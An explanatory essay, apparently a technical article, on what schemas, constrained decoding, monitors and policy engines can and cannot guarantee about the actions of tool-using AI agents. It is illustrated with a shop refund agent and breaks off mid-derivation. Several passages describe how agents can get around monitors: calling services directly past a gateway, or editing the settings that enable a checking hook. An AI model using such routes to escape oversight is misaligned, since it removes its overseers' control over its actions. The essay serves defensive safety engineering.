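# Syntactic and semantic guarantees in safety arguments for tool-using AI agents

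## Tool calls, safety cases and two kinds of guarantee

A tool-using AI agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that can act on the world, such as by looking up an order, issuing a refund or sending an email. The model only produces text. Some of that text is a *tool call*, a structured request to run an outside function, with a tool name and arguments. A program around the model then runs the function.

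Because tool calls have a fixed structure, other programs can inspect them before they run. A program can confirm that a refund amount is a number, that the agent is allowed to issue refunds, or that a lookup came before the payment. Developers can make checks like these nearly perfect. Safety is harder to guarantee because it depends on what the calls do to customers, files and bank accounts. Anyone who argues that an agent is safe because of its checks has to show how facts about the form of the calls support conclusions about their consequences.

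### From a proposed call to an action

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract. The developer supplies a *schema* for each tool, a machine-readable description of the fields a call may have and the types or values they may take. The model outputs a call that names a tool and fills in its fields. An orchestrating program, usually the developer's own application, reads the arguments, carries out the operation, such as a database query or a payment, and adds the result to the conversation. The model then makes another call or gives a final answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop in five steps and mentions refunds for lost orders as a typical use.

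A tool call involves a model, an orchestrating program, a tool and an effect in the world, and errors can arise at any point where one connects to the next. The model receives the tool's schema, its description and the results it returns, but never its code, so a misleading description misinforms the model about what a call will do.

A developer can add a *monitor*, a program outside the model that checks each proposed tool call against a *policy* before the call runs. A policy is a formal rule about which tool calls, or sequences of calls, the agent may make. Who can do this depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic runs the code for web search and a few other tools on its own servers, so the call has usually run by the time the developer's application sees it.

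Fatmi (2026) argues in *Faramesh* that the common protocols for connecting agents to tools check whether a message has the right structure, but not whether the action should run. Fatmi proposes a mandatory authorisation layer in front of every tool. Fatmi explicitly leaves the correctness of the agent's intent out of scope, so anyone who builds on that layer has to argue for it separately.

### Safety cases

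Safety engineers set out such arguments in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its spread from there to cars, healthcare, high-rise buildings and now the most capable AI models.

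A safety case has claims at the top, evidence at the bottom and arguments in between. For a shop's refund agent, the top claim might be that the agent will cause no unacceptable loss while it answers refund requests at this shop. The evidence might include test runs, a proof about the monitor and a year of logs. The argument gives the reasons why this evidence supports the claim. People sometimes leave the argument out. Feakins and colleagues point to an AI safety case in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence.

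*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked case for a coding agent with two further parts, warrants and defeaters. A *warrant* is the stated reason why a piece of evidence or a lower claim supports the claim above it. A *defeater* is a specific doubt that, if true, would break a step. The worked case concludes only that somebody could make the case for deploying the agent once the planned controls and evidence exist. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates claims that assert safety directly from claims that safety holds only under stated constraints. Most of the claims a monitor can support are conditional.

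### The refund agent

For example, a shop's service agent might have three tools: `get_order(order_id)`, `issue_refund(order_id, amount, order_date)` and `send_email(to, body)`. The shop allows refunds only to the buyer, up to $500 and within 90 days of purchase.

Real systems look much like this. AWS's documentation page *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a rule for a refund tool that allows one named user and checks the call's amount field against a $500 limit. The benchmark in *trajectory-judge* (2026) has a refund tool that checks that the order exists and has not already been refunded, and that the amount is positive and no larger than the order total. It does not check whether the purchase is eligible, so it will refund one that is too old to qualify.

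Suppose that on 1 December 2026 a customer writes that a coffee machine, order 7714, has stopped working. The agent calls `get_order`. The record shows a purchase on 12 August, a late delivery on 9 September and a price of $180. The agent then proposes:

`issue_refund(order_id="7714", amount=180, order_date="2026-09-09")`

The agent has put the delivery date where the purchase date belongs, and the purchase is 111 days old. The monitor still lets the call through, because every field has the right type, the agent is allowed to issue refunds, $180 is under the limit, the lookup came first, and the date in the call is 83 days old. The shop pays. The call is *wrong but valid*, meaning that it satisfies its schema but carries incorrect content. Constrained decoding, which generates only tokens that can still lead to a schema-valid output, would not have prevented the error, because the delivery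 date, 9 September, is also a valid date.

An obvious repair is for the monitor to take the purchase date from the order record and ignore the one the model supplies. OpenAI advises developers more generally not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already has. Its example is a `submit_refund()` tool with no parameters, where the application supplies the order number.

With the repair in place, suppose another customer asks for a $180 refund on a coffee grinder bought in October, falsely claiming that it arrived broken. The buyer, date and amount all match the shop's records, but the shop would never knowingly pay this refund. Its records don't show that the grinder, now in the customer's kitchen, arrived intact.

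The call can't be checked against the rule about the buyer, because `issue_refund` takes no recipient. The shop relies on the tool to send the money back to whoever paid. In other designs, the destination can be checked. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), an agent offers to refund a $989.70 tablet to a customer's Mastercard, although store policy allows only the original payment method or a gift card already on the customer's profile. A gate compares the proposed refund with the recorded order and returns the proposal for correction.

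### What a program can check

A *syntactic guarantee* is an assurance that a program can check from the call, the recorded history and trusted records, without judging what the action means or causes. Write *c* for the proposed call, *h* for the *trace* so far (the recorded sequence of the agent's tool calls and their results) and *R* for the trusted records. A syntactic guarantee on calls then has the form

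no call *c* runs unless *f*(*c*, *h*, *R*) = allow,

where *f* is some function that a program can compute. A *semantic claim* is a claim about whether an action is right, intended or harmless in the world. Its truth can change while *c*, *h* and *R* all stay the same, as it does with the grinder.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, defines a gate in nearly the same way, as a computable map from the history, the proposed action and a set of judges' scores to a decision to allow, block or replace that action. In practice *f* can be a small Python predicate over a tool's arguments and the state of a database, as the checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) are.

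The definition needs the word "trusted" because the coffee machine problem returns if *R* contains values that the model wrote. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) reads its facts from tool results and never from the model, so its guarantee should still hold if the model changes. In one set of 250 runs, the share of state-changing calls that broke the written rules fell from 86.9% without the gate to 7.1% with it. The lower figure is uncertain because it comes from only 28 calls, two of which broke the rules.

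In logic, syntax concerns the shape of formulas and proofs, while semantics concerns what makes a formula true, so "this trace satisfies this policy" is a semantic statement. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, writes this as π ⊨ φ, meaning that the plan π satisfies the formula φ. For a safety argument, the useful distinction is between what a program can check and what depends on the world. Under that distinction, π ⊨ φ counts as syntactic whenever a program can settle it from the trace. The survey also uses "semantic" in the everyday sense when it reports that language models turn English requirements into formulas that are syntactically valid but semantically wrong, meaning that the formulas are well formed but don't express what the person asked for.

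The definition fits some examples better than others, and it fits the amount field well. Whether 180 is at most 500 is a matter of arithmetic, while whether the shop owes this customer $180 is a semantic question, though a monitor can check part of it by comparing the amount with the order total.

An approved recipient list is also syntactic, because the monitor only has to look up the address. The lookup doesn't check whether the address belongs on the list or who reads the mail there now, which are facts about the world. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) has the same difficulty with labels such as "private" and "trusted" that have to be assigned while the agent runs. A program can enforce a rule about a label exactly, but if the label is wrong, it protects the wrong data.

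"Contains personal data" is where people most often go astray, I suspect because the phrase looks so much like a field.

Ray's running example is an assistant that handles email and payments. A program can decide exactly whether a transfer would break a daily cap per recipient, or whether an email comes after the user has revoked access, but only a fallible judge can decide whether an email contains personal data. A developer can still add related syntactic checks, such as a pattern match for card numbers or a rule that a classifier's score must stay below 0.3. These checks give real guarantees, but only about patterns and scores. An email reading "the woman in flat 4 is back in hospital" would pass the card-number check even though it discloses somebody's health. Ray says that "certified" in the paper does not mean universal semantic safety.

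Shell commands are harder to reason about. Anthropic publishes a schema for a `bash` tool, which runs commands on a computer, and a monitor can check the text of a command against a list of allowed programs. But `sh cleanup.sh` runs whatever commands `cleanup.sh` contains at that moment, and the agent may have written that file two calls earlier. No general method can determine from an arbitrary program's text everything it will do. A refund tool with three typed fields is easier to reason about mainly because its designer limited in advance what it can do.

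### Two meanings of "safety"

In computer science a *safety property* is a rule on traces whose every violation shows at some definite step. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, state it formally. Let *P* be the set of executions that the rule allows, and let σ<sub>i</sub> be the first *i* steps of an execution σ. Then *P* is a safety property if and only if

for every σ ∉ *P* there is an *i* such that, for every continuation β, σ<sub>i</sub>β ∉ *P*.

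A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a specific step, after which nothing can repair the trace. "No refund before a lookup" qualifies because a lookup made after the refund doesn't fix the violation. "An email eventually follows every refund" is not a safety property, since the email may still come however long it has been delayed. The term appears in work on monitors because Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a mechanism that only watches execution and stops it can enforce only safety properties.

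A safety property in this sense need not involve harm. Alpern and Schneider speak informally of a "bad thing" that must not happen, but their only restriction is that if it does happen, it happens at an identifiable point. One of their examples is serving customers out of turn. A rule that every email must open with "Dear" would also be a safety property.

Safety engineers use the word "safety" differently. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft international standards, defines it as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Leveson's *Safety-III* (2026) prefers freedom from unacceptable losses, which the system's stakeholders identify. That definition suits the refund agent better, because a shop can list lost money and leaked addresses as losses without asking whether they count as property damage under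 the ISO/IEC guide.

Leveson uses a gun to show that safety depends on context. The gun works equally well in an empty desert and a crowded mall, but firing it is safe only in the desert. The same is true of tool calls. A `send_email` call containing an order summary is harmless while the address belongs to the buyer, but breaches the buyer's privacy once the address has passed to a stranger. If the shop's records still list the address as the buyer's, the call, the trace and the records are identical in both cases, so any monitor must give the same verdict.

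ISO/IEC advises writers to avoid "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives where possible and to name the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". Work on agents would benefit from the same practice. "Lookup-before-refund monitor" is a clumsy name, but it doesn't imply that customers will come to no harm.

### The inference from form to consequence

A developer who wants to argue from the shop's controls to the safety of its agent needs an inference of roughly this form:

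1. The call is well formed.
2. The agent has permission to make it.
3. The call comes in a permitted sequence.
4. Its data comes from permitted sources and goes to permitted places.
5. The formal rules match what the people who wanted them meant.
6. The tool does what its description says.

Therefore, no unacceptable harm follows.

A program can check premises 1 to 4 if it has trusted records and labels. Premises 5 and 6 are semantic claims, so a safety case should state them explicitly as warrants and support them with separate evidence.

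Premise 5 fails in the coffee machine example. The shop meant 90 days from purchase, but its rule tested whatever date the model supplied. AWS's example contains a small mismatch of the same kind. The requirement in English limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the formal rule tests whether the amount is less than 500. A refund of exactly $500 meets the requirement but fails the rule, so this mismatch happens to err on the side of caution.

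Even if all six premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow. Suppose a shop sets a rule of "no refund over $500" and means exactly that, but has never thought about a customer who falsely reports forty orders broken in one week. Each refund is well formed and permitted, and the tool pays the buyer as described, but the shop can lose $20,000. The argument also needs the premise that the rules people intended are enough to keep losses tolerable in this use, which no schema or monitor can establish.

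## What a schema guarantees about a tool call

Of the six premises between a tool call and the claim that no unacceptable harm follows, developers come closest to proving the first, that the call is well formed. For the refund tool, a well-formed call is one that fits a schema such as this, written in JSON Schema, the usual language for describing structured data:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
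    "order_id":   {"type": "string"},
    "amount":     {"type": "number", "maximum": 500},
    "order_date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"}
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount", "order_date"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `additionalProperties` line rules out any field that the schema does not list.

A developer can put this schema in the prompt, validate the reply and ask again if validation fails. Amit Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested that method on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and 1,126 of 3,997 attempts failed. Most often, the model had wrapped its JSON in the marks that display code in a chat window. Stripping the marks made only 48.0% of those replies valid, because the others also broke another rule, usually a length limit. The models differed greatly. On one set of questions, Opus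 4.8 averaged 3.04 attempts to complete a three-step pipeline, so it almost never had to retry, while Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96.

Constrained decoding makes most of these retries unnecessary.

### From the schema to the next token

OpenAI added constrained decoding to its API in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), training a model on complicated schemas had brought it to 93% on the company's own test of schema-following, which was still too unreliable for developers. Adding constrained decoding raised the score to 100%.

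A language model writes one *token* at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and ordinary software picks one. Constrained decoding intervenes between those two events:

1. Before the model starts, the software compiles the schema into a *grammar* *G*, a set of rules for building strings. The grammar's *language*, *L*(*G*), is the set of all complete strings that the rules can build.
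2. At each step the software takes the output so far, *o*, and finds the set of allowed tokens, *A*(*o*). A token belongs to *A*(*o*) if some string in *L*(*G*) begins with *o* followed by that token. The special token that ends the output belongs to it only if *o* is already a complete string in *L*(*G*).
3. A mask sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. The software divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
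5. It samples a token from the result, appends it to *o* and goes back to step 2, until it samples the end token.

If *p* is the model's own probability for token *t*, given the prompt *x* and the output so far, then the software samples from

*q*(*t* | *x*, *o*) = *p*(*t* | *x*, *o*) / Σ<sub>*u* ∈ *A*(*o*)</sub> *p*(*u* | *x*, *o*) if *t* ∈ *A*(*o*), and 0 otherwise.

OpenAI compiles schemas into context-free grammars, which can describe objects nested to any depth. Other tools use finite-state machines, which generally can't. Either can handle the refund call, because its three fields aren't nested.

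Suppose the agent is writing the refund call for the coffee machine. The table shows two of the steps, with invented probabilities and only a few candidate tokens. The grammar covers types and formats but not the $500 maximum, because some providers' decoders, including Anthropic's, don't support numeric limits.

| Output so far ends with | Candidate token | Model's probability | Allowed | Probability after the mask |
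|---|---|---|---|---|
| `"amount": ` | `180` | 0.54 | yes | 0.90 |
| | `900` | 0.06 | yes | 0.10 |
| | `"` | 0.30 | no | 0 |
| | `$` | 0.10 | no | 0 |
| `"order_date": "2026-` | `09` | 0.57 | yes | 0.60 |
| | `08` | 0.38 | yes | 0.40 |
| | `Sep` | 0.05 | no | 0 |

For the amount, the mask removes the dollar sign and the quotation mark, which would have started a piece of text where a number belongs. As a result, both the correct amount and the incorrect $900 become much more likely. For the date, the mask removes `Sep`, but the month of delivery, which is wrong, is still one and a half times as likely as the month of purchase. The ratio doesn't change because step 4 divides every surviving probability by the same sum, so *q*(*a*)/*q*(*b*) = *p*(*a*)/*p*(*b*) for any two allowed tokens *a* and *b*.

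### The theorem and its conditions

Every output that finishes with the end token is guaranteed to be a string in *L*(*G*), because the end token has probability zero until the output is such a string. Restricting all the other tokens keeps the software from reaching a point where no valid way to finish remains.

The proof does not depend on *p*, so the theorem also holds for an untrained model with random weights, whose refund calls would be well-formed but have random amounts.

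The grammar has to match the schema for "the output is in *L*(*G*)" to imply "the call fits the schema". *Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models* (2025), a comparison of six constrained-decoding systems, describes two kinds of mismatch. An *under-constrained* system allows outputs that the schema forbids, which breaks the guarantee. An *over-constrained* system blocks outputs that the schema permits, possibly including the correct call. The software also has to compute the mask correctly at every step, and the output has to reach the end token. The theorem doesn't guarantee that it will, because a free-text field can continue indefinitely.

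Masking one token at a time can also change the model's answer. The same comparison gives a hypothetical case in which the right answer is 89000 and the unconstrained model would write "89,000". The decoder blocks the comma, and the model writes an extra zero instead, which makes 890000. A more faithful method would sample each valid output *y* in proportion to the model's probability for the whole output, *p*(*y*) / Σ<sub>*z* ∈ *L*(*G*)</sub> *p*(*z*). That would require weighing every possible ending before choosing the next token, whereas the ordinary mask only checks that a valid ending exists, however improbable.

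### Exceptions in the providers' documentation

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists several cases in which a response may not match its schema. If the model refuses a request on safety grounds, the refusal takes precedence over the schema. The response still has a success status code, so the application has to check a separate field for the reason the model stopped. That field also shows whether the output was cut off at its token limit. A truncated refund call might end at `"amount": 18`. A strict parser would reject it because the closing brace is missing, but a program that tries to repair broken JSON could pay the customer $18 even if the intended amount was larger.

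Capitalisation mismatches are harder to notice because the response completes normally, with no error and no unusual reason for stopping. When a field must take one of a fixed list of text values (an *enum*), the model may return a value capitalised differently from the one in the list. In Anthropic's example, the list contains "Conversation topic 3" and the model outputs "Conversation Topic 3". Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when they compare such values.

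Anthropic's decoder doesn't enforce numeric limits, which is the most important exception for the refund agent. If a developer sends Anthropic the schema above unchanged, the API returns an error because of `maximum`. Most of Anthropic's helper libraries for structured replies avoid the error by moving the limit into the field's description, where the model reads it as text. Only some helpers then check the reply against the original limit. In TypeScript, `zodOutputFormat()` does but `jsonSchemaOutputFormat()` doesn't, so with the second a reply proposing a $900 refund would pass even though the developer's code sets a limit of $500.

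AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models* describes the same error for numeric limits on Bedrock, its service for running models from several companies. It also describes a `default` value as only a hint to the model.

A grammar can enforce a numeric limit on refunds. For example, it could list every whole-dollar amount from 0 to 500. But if a provider doesn't support numeric limits in its schemas, a separate program has to check the amount before the refund runs.

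Developers must also turn on enforcement for each tool, using a setting called `strict`. Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools in a request and 24 optional parameters across them. It advises developers who reach these limits to reserve the setting for tools where a violation would cause real problems. An agent with forty tools may therefore have the guarantee for only half of them, and a safety case that relies on the guarantee should list the tools it covers.

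### Schemas that decoders can't enforce

Grammars often fail to match real schemas. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* reports tests on 9,558 schemas from real software, in which the coverage of popular implementations fell as low as 50%. Some schemas contain rules that no context-free grammar can express, such as a ban on repeated items in a list. Others compile into grammars with too many states to handle, and tokens don't always line up with the boundaries between a grammar's parts.

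The alternative in that paper is to validate the finished output and send any errors back to the model. This reached 95% coverage and typically added one to three seconds per schema.

Validation may be a better foundation for safety than constrained decoding. If the application refuses to run any call that fails validation, no invalid call runs, however the model produced it. This guarantee takes the same form as a monitor's and depends on a validator that developers can test separately from the model. Constrained decoding mostly saves time and reduces failed attempts. Developers can use both, and a validator can enforce the $500 maximum even where the decoder doesn't.

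Tool schemas are among the easier schemas to handle. In *Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models*, four open-source systems produced valid output for 93% to 96% of a set of function-call schemas, but for 3% to 41% of GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields. The systems also failed in different ways across the 45 categories of the official JSON Schema test suite. Guidance refused to compile at least one schema in each of 25 categories, but was under-constrained, meaning it allowed output the schema forbids, in only one. XGrammar had compile errors in only three categories but was under-constrained in 38. Guidance's pattern is much easier to build a safety argument on, because a developer sees a compile error at once, whereas an under-constrained grammar appears to work.

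Those figures date from January 2025, and the software has changed since. In *STAGE* (2026), a study of training models for structured output, XGrammar compiled 798 of 851 test schemas. That is good coverage, but a schema that compiles can still be under-constrained.

### Valid calls with wrong contents

OpenAI warned in its launch announcement that the model "may still make mistakes within the values of the JSON object". Several researchers have since measured how often models make such mistakes by giving them the same tasks with and without schema enforcement.

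*The Constraint Tax* (Jaideep Ray, 2026) tested three models with fewer than two billion parameters on short reasoning problems, and one of them also on 200 calendar requests. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models of up to four billion parameters on 14 tasks. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Luv Verma, 2026) used version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which compares the function and arguments in a call with the expected ones but does not run the tool. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) used a new test with 300 restaurant orders.

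| Study | Model | Task | Valid, off → on | Correct, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Constraint Tax* | three models under 2B | short problems | 61.5% → 100% | 19.7% → 11.0% |
| *The Constraint Tax* | Qwen2.5-1.5B | calendar calls | 100% → 100% | 91.5% → 48.0% |
| Chavan | Llama-3.2-1B | 14 mixed tasks | 78.6% → 100% | 77.1% → 98.6% |
| Luv Verma | Qwen3-8B | BFCL v4 | 84.5% → 100% | 52.0% → 57.5% |
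| Luv Verma | Llama-3.1-8B | BFCL v4 | 100% → 100% | 55.5% → 55.5% |
| Li | GPT-OSS 120B | restaurant orders | 100% → 100% | 83.0% → 81.3% |

With enforcement on, validity is 100% in every row, but correctness rises in some and falls in others. (The drop in Li's row is too small to distinguish from chance.)

In the first row, wrong but valid outputs rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, but many of the new ones replaced outputs that a parser would have rejected. Correct answers in usable JSON fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. Downstream software therefore lost few answers it could have used, but it also lost the warning that broken JSON gives.

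The calendar result is more troubling because every call was already valid. Of the 104 calls that were wrong under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in their duration. One request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute booking, which a calendar program would accept. The three models are very small, and one, SmolLM2-1.7B, became more accurate on the short problems under enforcement.

One likely reason for the losses is that a schema with only an answer field leaves the model nowhere to work the answer out. In *The Constraint Tax*, the largest fall was in two-step arithmetic, from 32.2% to 5.3%. In a smaller trial in the same paper, answers were correct 26.8% of the time with only an answer field, 36.5% with an added reasoning field, and 40.7% when the model solved the problem first and formatted the answer afterwards.

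Two studies of school maths problems disagree about how enforcing a schema affects accuracy. Luv Verma found that enforcing JSON cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 80.5% to 55.2%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's by only 1.2 points. *Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models* reports that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8% with a schema that had a reasoning field as well as an answer field. The reasoning field may explain the difference, which is plausible but untested, since the studies also used different software and prompts. A deployer would need to measure the effect on the exact model and schema in use.

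Enforcing a schema helps most when the model has the right value in the wrong form. In Chavan's receipt task, two models wrote prices as text, and forcing them to write numbers raised their scores from zero to full marks. Enforcement could not add an action that the model had left out. Qwen3-0.6B only ever searched when asked to search the web and then send an email, and the schema accepted a single call. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under one decoder, but its email body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The model still got full marks because the scorer checked only that the fields were present.

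On BFCL, schema enforcement changed accuracy by 0.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose calls were already valid. Qwen3-8B gained 5.5 points, probably because enforcement fixed calls that were right in substance but malformed. Luv Verma also tested requests where the correct response was to make no call. Qwen3-8B made no call in 91.5% of these cases, and Mistral-7B in only 46.0%. A schema constrains how the model writes a call once it has begun one, so it would not stop a shop's agent from issuing a well-formed refund that nobody requested.

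Li's restaurant-order task is the closest of these to the refund agent, because the application would charge money and make food based on the model's output. Li counted an acceptance as unsafe if the order conflicted with an allergy or a diet, or named something that was not on the menu. Qwen3-30B, for example, accepted the order "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries". GPT-OSS 120B made no unsafe acceptances with enforcement on and one in 300 with it off. Enforcement reduced the rate of unsafe acceptances for the two smallest models, from 13.3% to 8.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.0% to 41.7% for Gemma-2-2B, but all of Gemma's remaining unsafe acceptances were in valid JSON.

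Stronger models also produce output that fits the schema but contains wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on answering questions about supplied documents in JSON. On 5,000 text records, the best model, GLM-4.7, got 83.0% of the values right. GPT-5.4 fitted the schema 99.97% of the time and got 82.5% of the values right, but only 48.6% of its answers were right in every field. The scoring is strict, giving no credit for "United States" where the key has "American", and the models ran with their reasoning switched off or turned down. The 17% of values that GLM-4.7 missed therefore overestimates its real errors.

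Most of that benchmark put the schema in the prompt without enforcing it. In a side test on 115 meeting transcripts, Singh and colleagues enforced it for three models, and the share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 points. GPT-5.4's validity fell from 86.9% to 80.8%. Truncation could be one cause, because the test capped outputs at 2,048 tokens.

There is less evidence on the frontier models of late 2026, because most comparisons with and without enforcement use small open models. The available results suggest that the strongest models rarely get the form wrong any more. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models each gave 1,490 responses with no formatting errors, yet the best score, from Opus 5, was 59.2%. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 producing valid-looking calendar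 files that scheduled meetings when the attendees were unavailable. *Agent Seer* (2026) sorted faulty tool arguments by their main defect and found 223 records with inaccurate values, compared with 35 with format errors and 31 with type errors. As models improve, they make fewer of the errors a schema can prevent, and most of the errors that remain are ones it can't detect.

An invalid call isn't always wrong. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) rearranged the tools familiar to the models, then compared rejecting invalid calls with executing whatever action each call decoded to. For Qwen3-4B, 544 of 2,748 episodes succeeded when the software executed the invalid calls. A refund agent's validity rate therefore can't substitute for its error rate, because valid calls can also be wrong.

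### What narrow fields add

A schema contributes most to safety when its fields are narrow. In a small natural experiment within *SPRING-5* (2026), a study of tool documentation, models often filled a field with a sentinel, a placeholder for a missing value. The sentinel appeared in 721 of 3,577 text values but in none of the 789 integers, 164 decimals and 944 true-or-false values, where the type ruled it out.

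Suppose the shop adds a `method` field to the refund tool, and the schema permits only three values: card, gift card and store credit. The model can still pick the wrong one, but a person can decide whether the shop could tolerate each mistake by considering three outcomes rather than everything the model might write.

The `body` field of `send_email` is free text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 200-token email has 10<sup>1000</sup> possible token sequences. Some of them promise a customer $5,000 or contain another customer's address. Nobody can review them all in advance, so the safety argument has to rest on evidence about what the model tends to write, or on checks of the finished text.

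A tool that runs shell commands may have a single `command` field with the same schema as the body field of an email tool, `{"type": "string"}`. Constrained decoding guarantees only that each value is a string. A mail server delivers that string for somebody to read, but a shell executes it, so one string can delete a directory or upload a database. If the agent only needs to restart one of three services, a tool that accepts just those three names is much easier to defend in a safety argument than a shell.

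An application can also write a new schema for each conversation. If `order_id` lists only the logged-in customer's orders, the decoder stops the agent from naming anyone else's order, provided the login is correct. Each new schema must be compiled, which can take about 90 seconds on Bedrock. Personal data in the schema can also end up somewhere unexpected, because Anthropic caches schemas separately from messages for up to 24 hours. Cached schemas don't have the same protections for health data as messages, and Anthropic forbids protected health information in them.

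Narrow fields can also cause errors. The refund schema requires a date in `order_date`, so an agent without the date can only make a valid call by guessing. AWS recommends allowing `null` in fields that might have no answer, and Li's restaurant schema has a status for orders that need clarification. The refund tool can instead drop `order_date` once the monitor reads the date from the order record. A schema's list of allowed values can also leave out the right answer. In *SPRING-5*, some of the expected values were missing from the list.

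## What a permission guarantees about an action

A refund call can fit its schema and still come from an agent that should never issue refunds. To get from a call's form to its consequences, the safety argument uses a second premise, that the agent has permission to make the call. This premise depends on the monitor. In the early 1970s, security engineers worked out what a monitor needs on computers with untrusted users.

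### The monitor and its requirements

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them would try to take control of it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended a *reference monitor*, which checks a program's attempts to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must check every attempt, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

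The first requirement is easy to miss with agents, because they often have several ways to reach the same service. AWS sells a monitor for agents, AgentCore Policy, which became generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). It works inside a gateway between the agent and its tools. In its documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS promises a check on every action that goes through the gateway. An agent that also has an open shell could call the payment service directly, bypassing the gateway. Brooker, an AWS engineer who works on agent safety, points out in *Agent Safety is a Box* that AWS's runtime stops an agent from sending network traffic anywhere except the gateway. A developer who uses the gateway with an agent on a laptop would need some other way to block routes that bypass it.

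Faramesh, the authorisation layer that Fatmi proposes, blocks bypasses at the point of execution. The component that executes actions rejects any request that lacks a signed approval for that exact action, and in one test all 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed. Fatmi also reports "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, where coverage is one minus the share of execution attempts that ran without a valid approval. Taken literally, seven in every 10,000 attempts got past a boundary that Fatmi calls non-bypassable. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test deliberately injected, but Anderson's requirement was "always", so a safety case would need to explain these exceptions.

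Tampering is a concern wherever the monitor runs close to the agent. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes the Open Agent Passport, which checks calls through a hook in the agent's framework, the software that runs the model and its tools. Uchibeke states that the guarantee holds only if the framework calls the hook correctly and has not been compromised. This assumption is hard to defend if a coding agent can edit the settings file that turns the hook on.

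Anderson's third requirement ruled out most software of the time. One operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check completely. A policy engine can be much smaller, but it is only one part of the *trusted base*, meaning everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. The trusted base also includes the gateway, the network rules around it and the service that logs customers in. Anderson likewise left proof of users' identity, physical security and communications to other controls.

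The policy also has to be enforced. AWS lets developers run policies in a mode that logs whether each action would have been allowed but blocks nothing. This mode is useful for testing, but developers can easily forget that it is on.

### Amazon's rules in Cedar

AgentCore policies are written in Cedar, the language of the $500 refund rule described earlier. Each policy permits or forbids calls by specifying a principal (who is asking), an action (here, a tool) and a resource (here, the gateway), and it can add conditions. The gateway allows a call only if at least one `permit` policy matches and no `forbid` policy does.

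Saltzer and Schroeder recommended blocking by default in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). With that default, if the shop forgets to write a rule, a customer fails to get a refund and complains. If the default were to allow, the same oversight would let refunds through, and perhaps nobody would notice.

Cedar has no loops and keeps no memory of earlier requests, so AWS can translate a set of policies into mathematical formulas and prove facts about every possible request. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a discount rule that excludes limited-edition products. Someone adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders of more than 200 units. The analysis shows that the new rule allows more than the old one, since an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. People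 reading the rule could easily miss this because the added condition makes it look stricter.

AWS can also draft Cedar policies from English, which raises the separate question of whether the rule matches what the person meant.

### Facts from a token and facts from the model

Another of AWS's discount rules applies to Platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a signed token, a record that the login service creates and signs cryptographically, so the model can't change the tier without breaking the signature. But the order quantity comes from the model's tool call. AWS draws this distinction and adds that Cedar will reject any model-supplied argument outside the allowed values.

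How much a rule about an argument guarantees depends on what the tool does with that argument. For example, the model supplies the amount of a refund and may be wrong about what the shop owes. A rule that the amount must be under $500 still limits the payment, because the tool pays exactly the amount in the call.

The order date works differently. AWS's example forbids the refund tool whenever this condition holds:

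`context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d")) < context.system.now`

The prefix `context.input` marks a value from the tool call. The rule adds 90 days to the date in the call and blocks the refund if the result is in the past. AWS concludes that the gateway will deny every refund requested more than 90 days after the order date.

The rule proves less than that. Let *d* be the date in the call, *D* the date on which the customer really bought the item, and *t* today's date, all counted in days. For every refund that runs, the rule guarantees

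*t* − *d* ≤ 90.

The shop wants

*t* − *D* ≤ 90.

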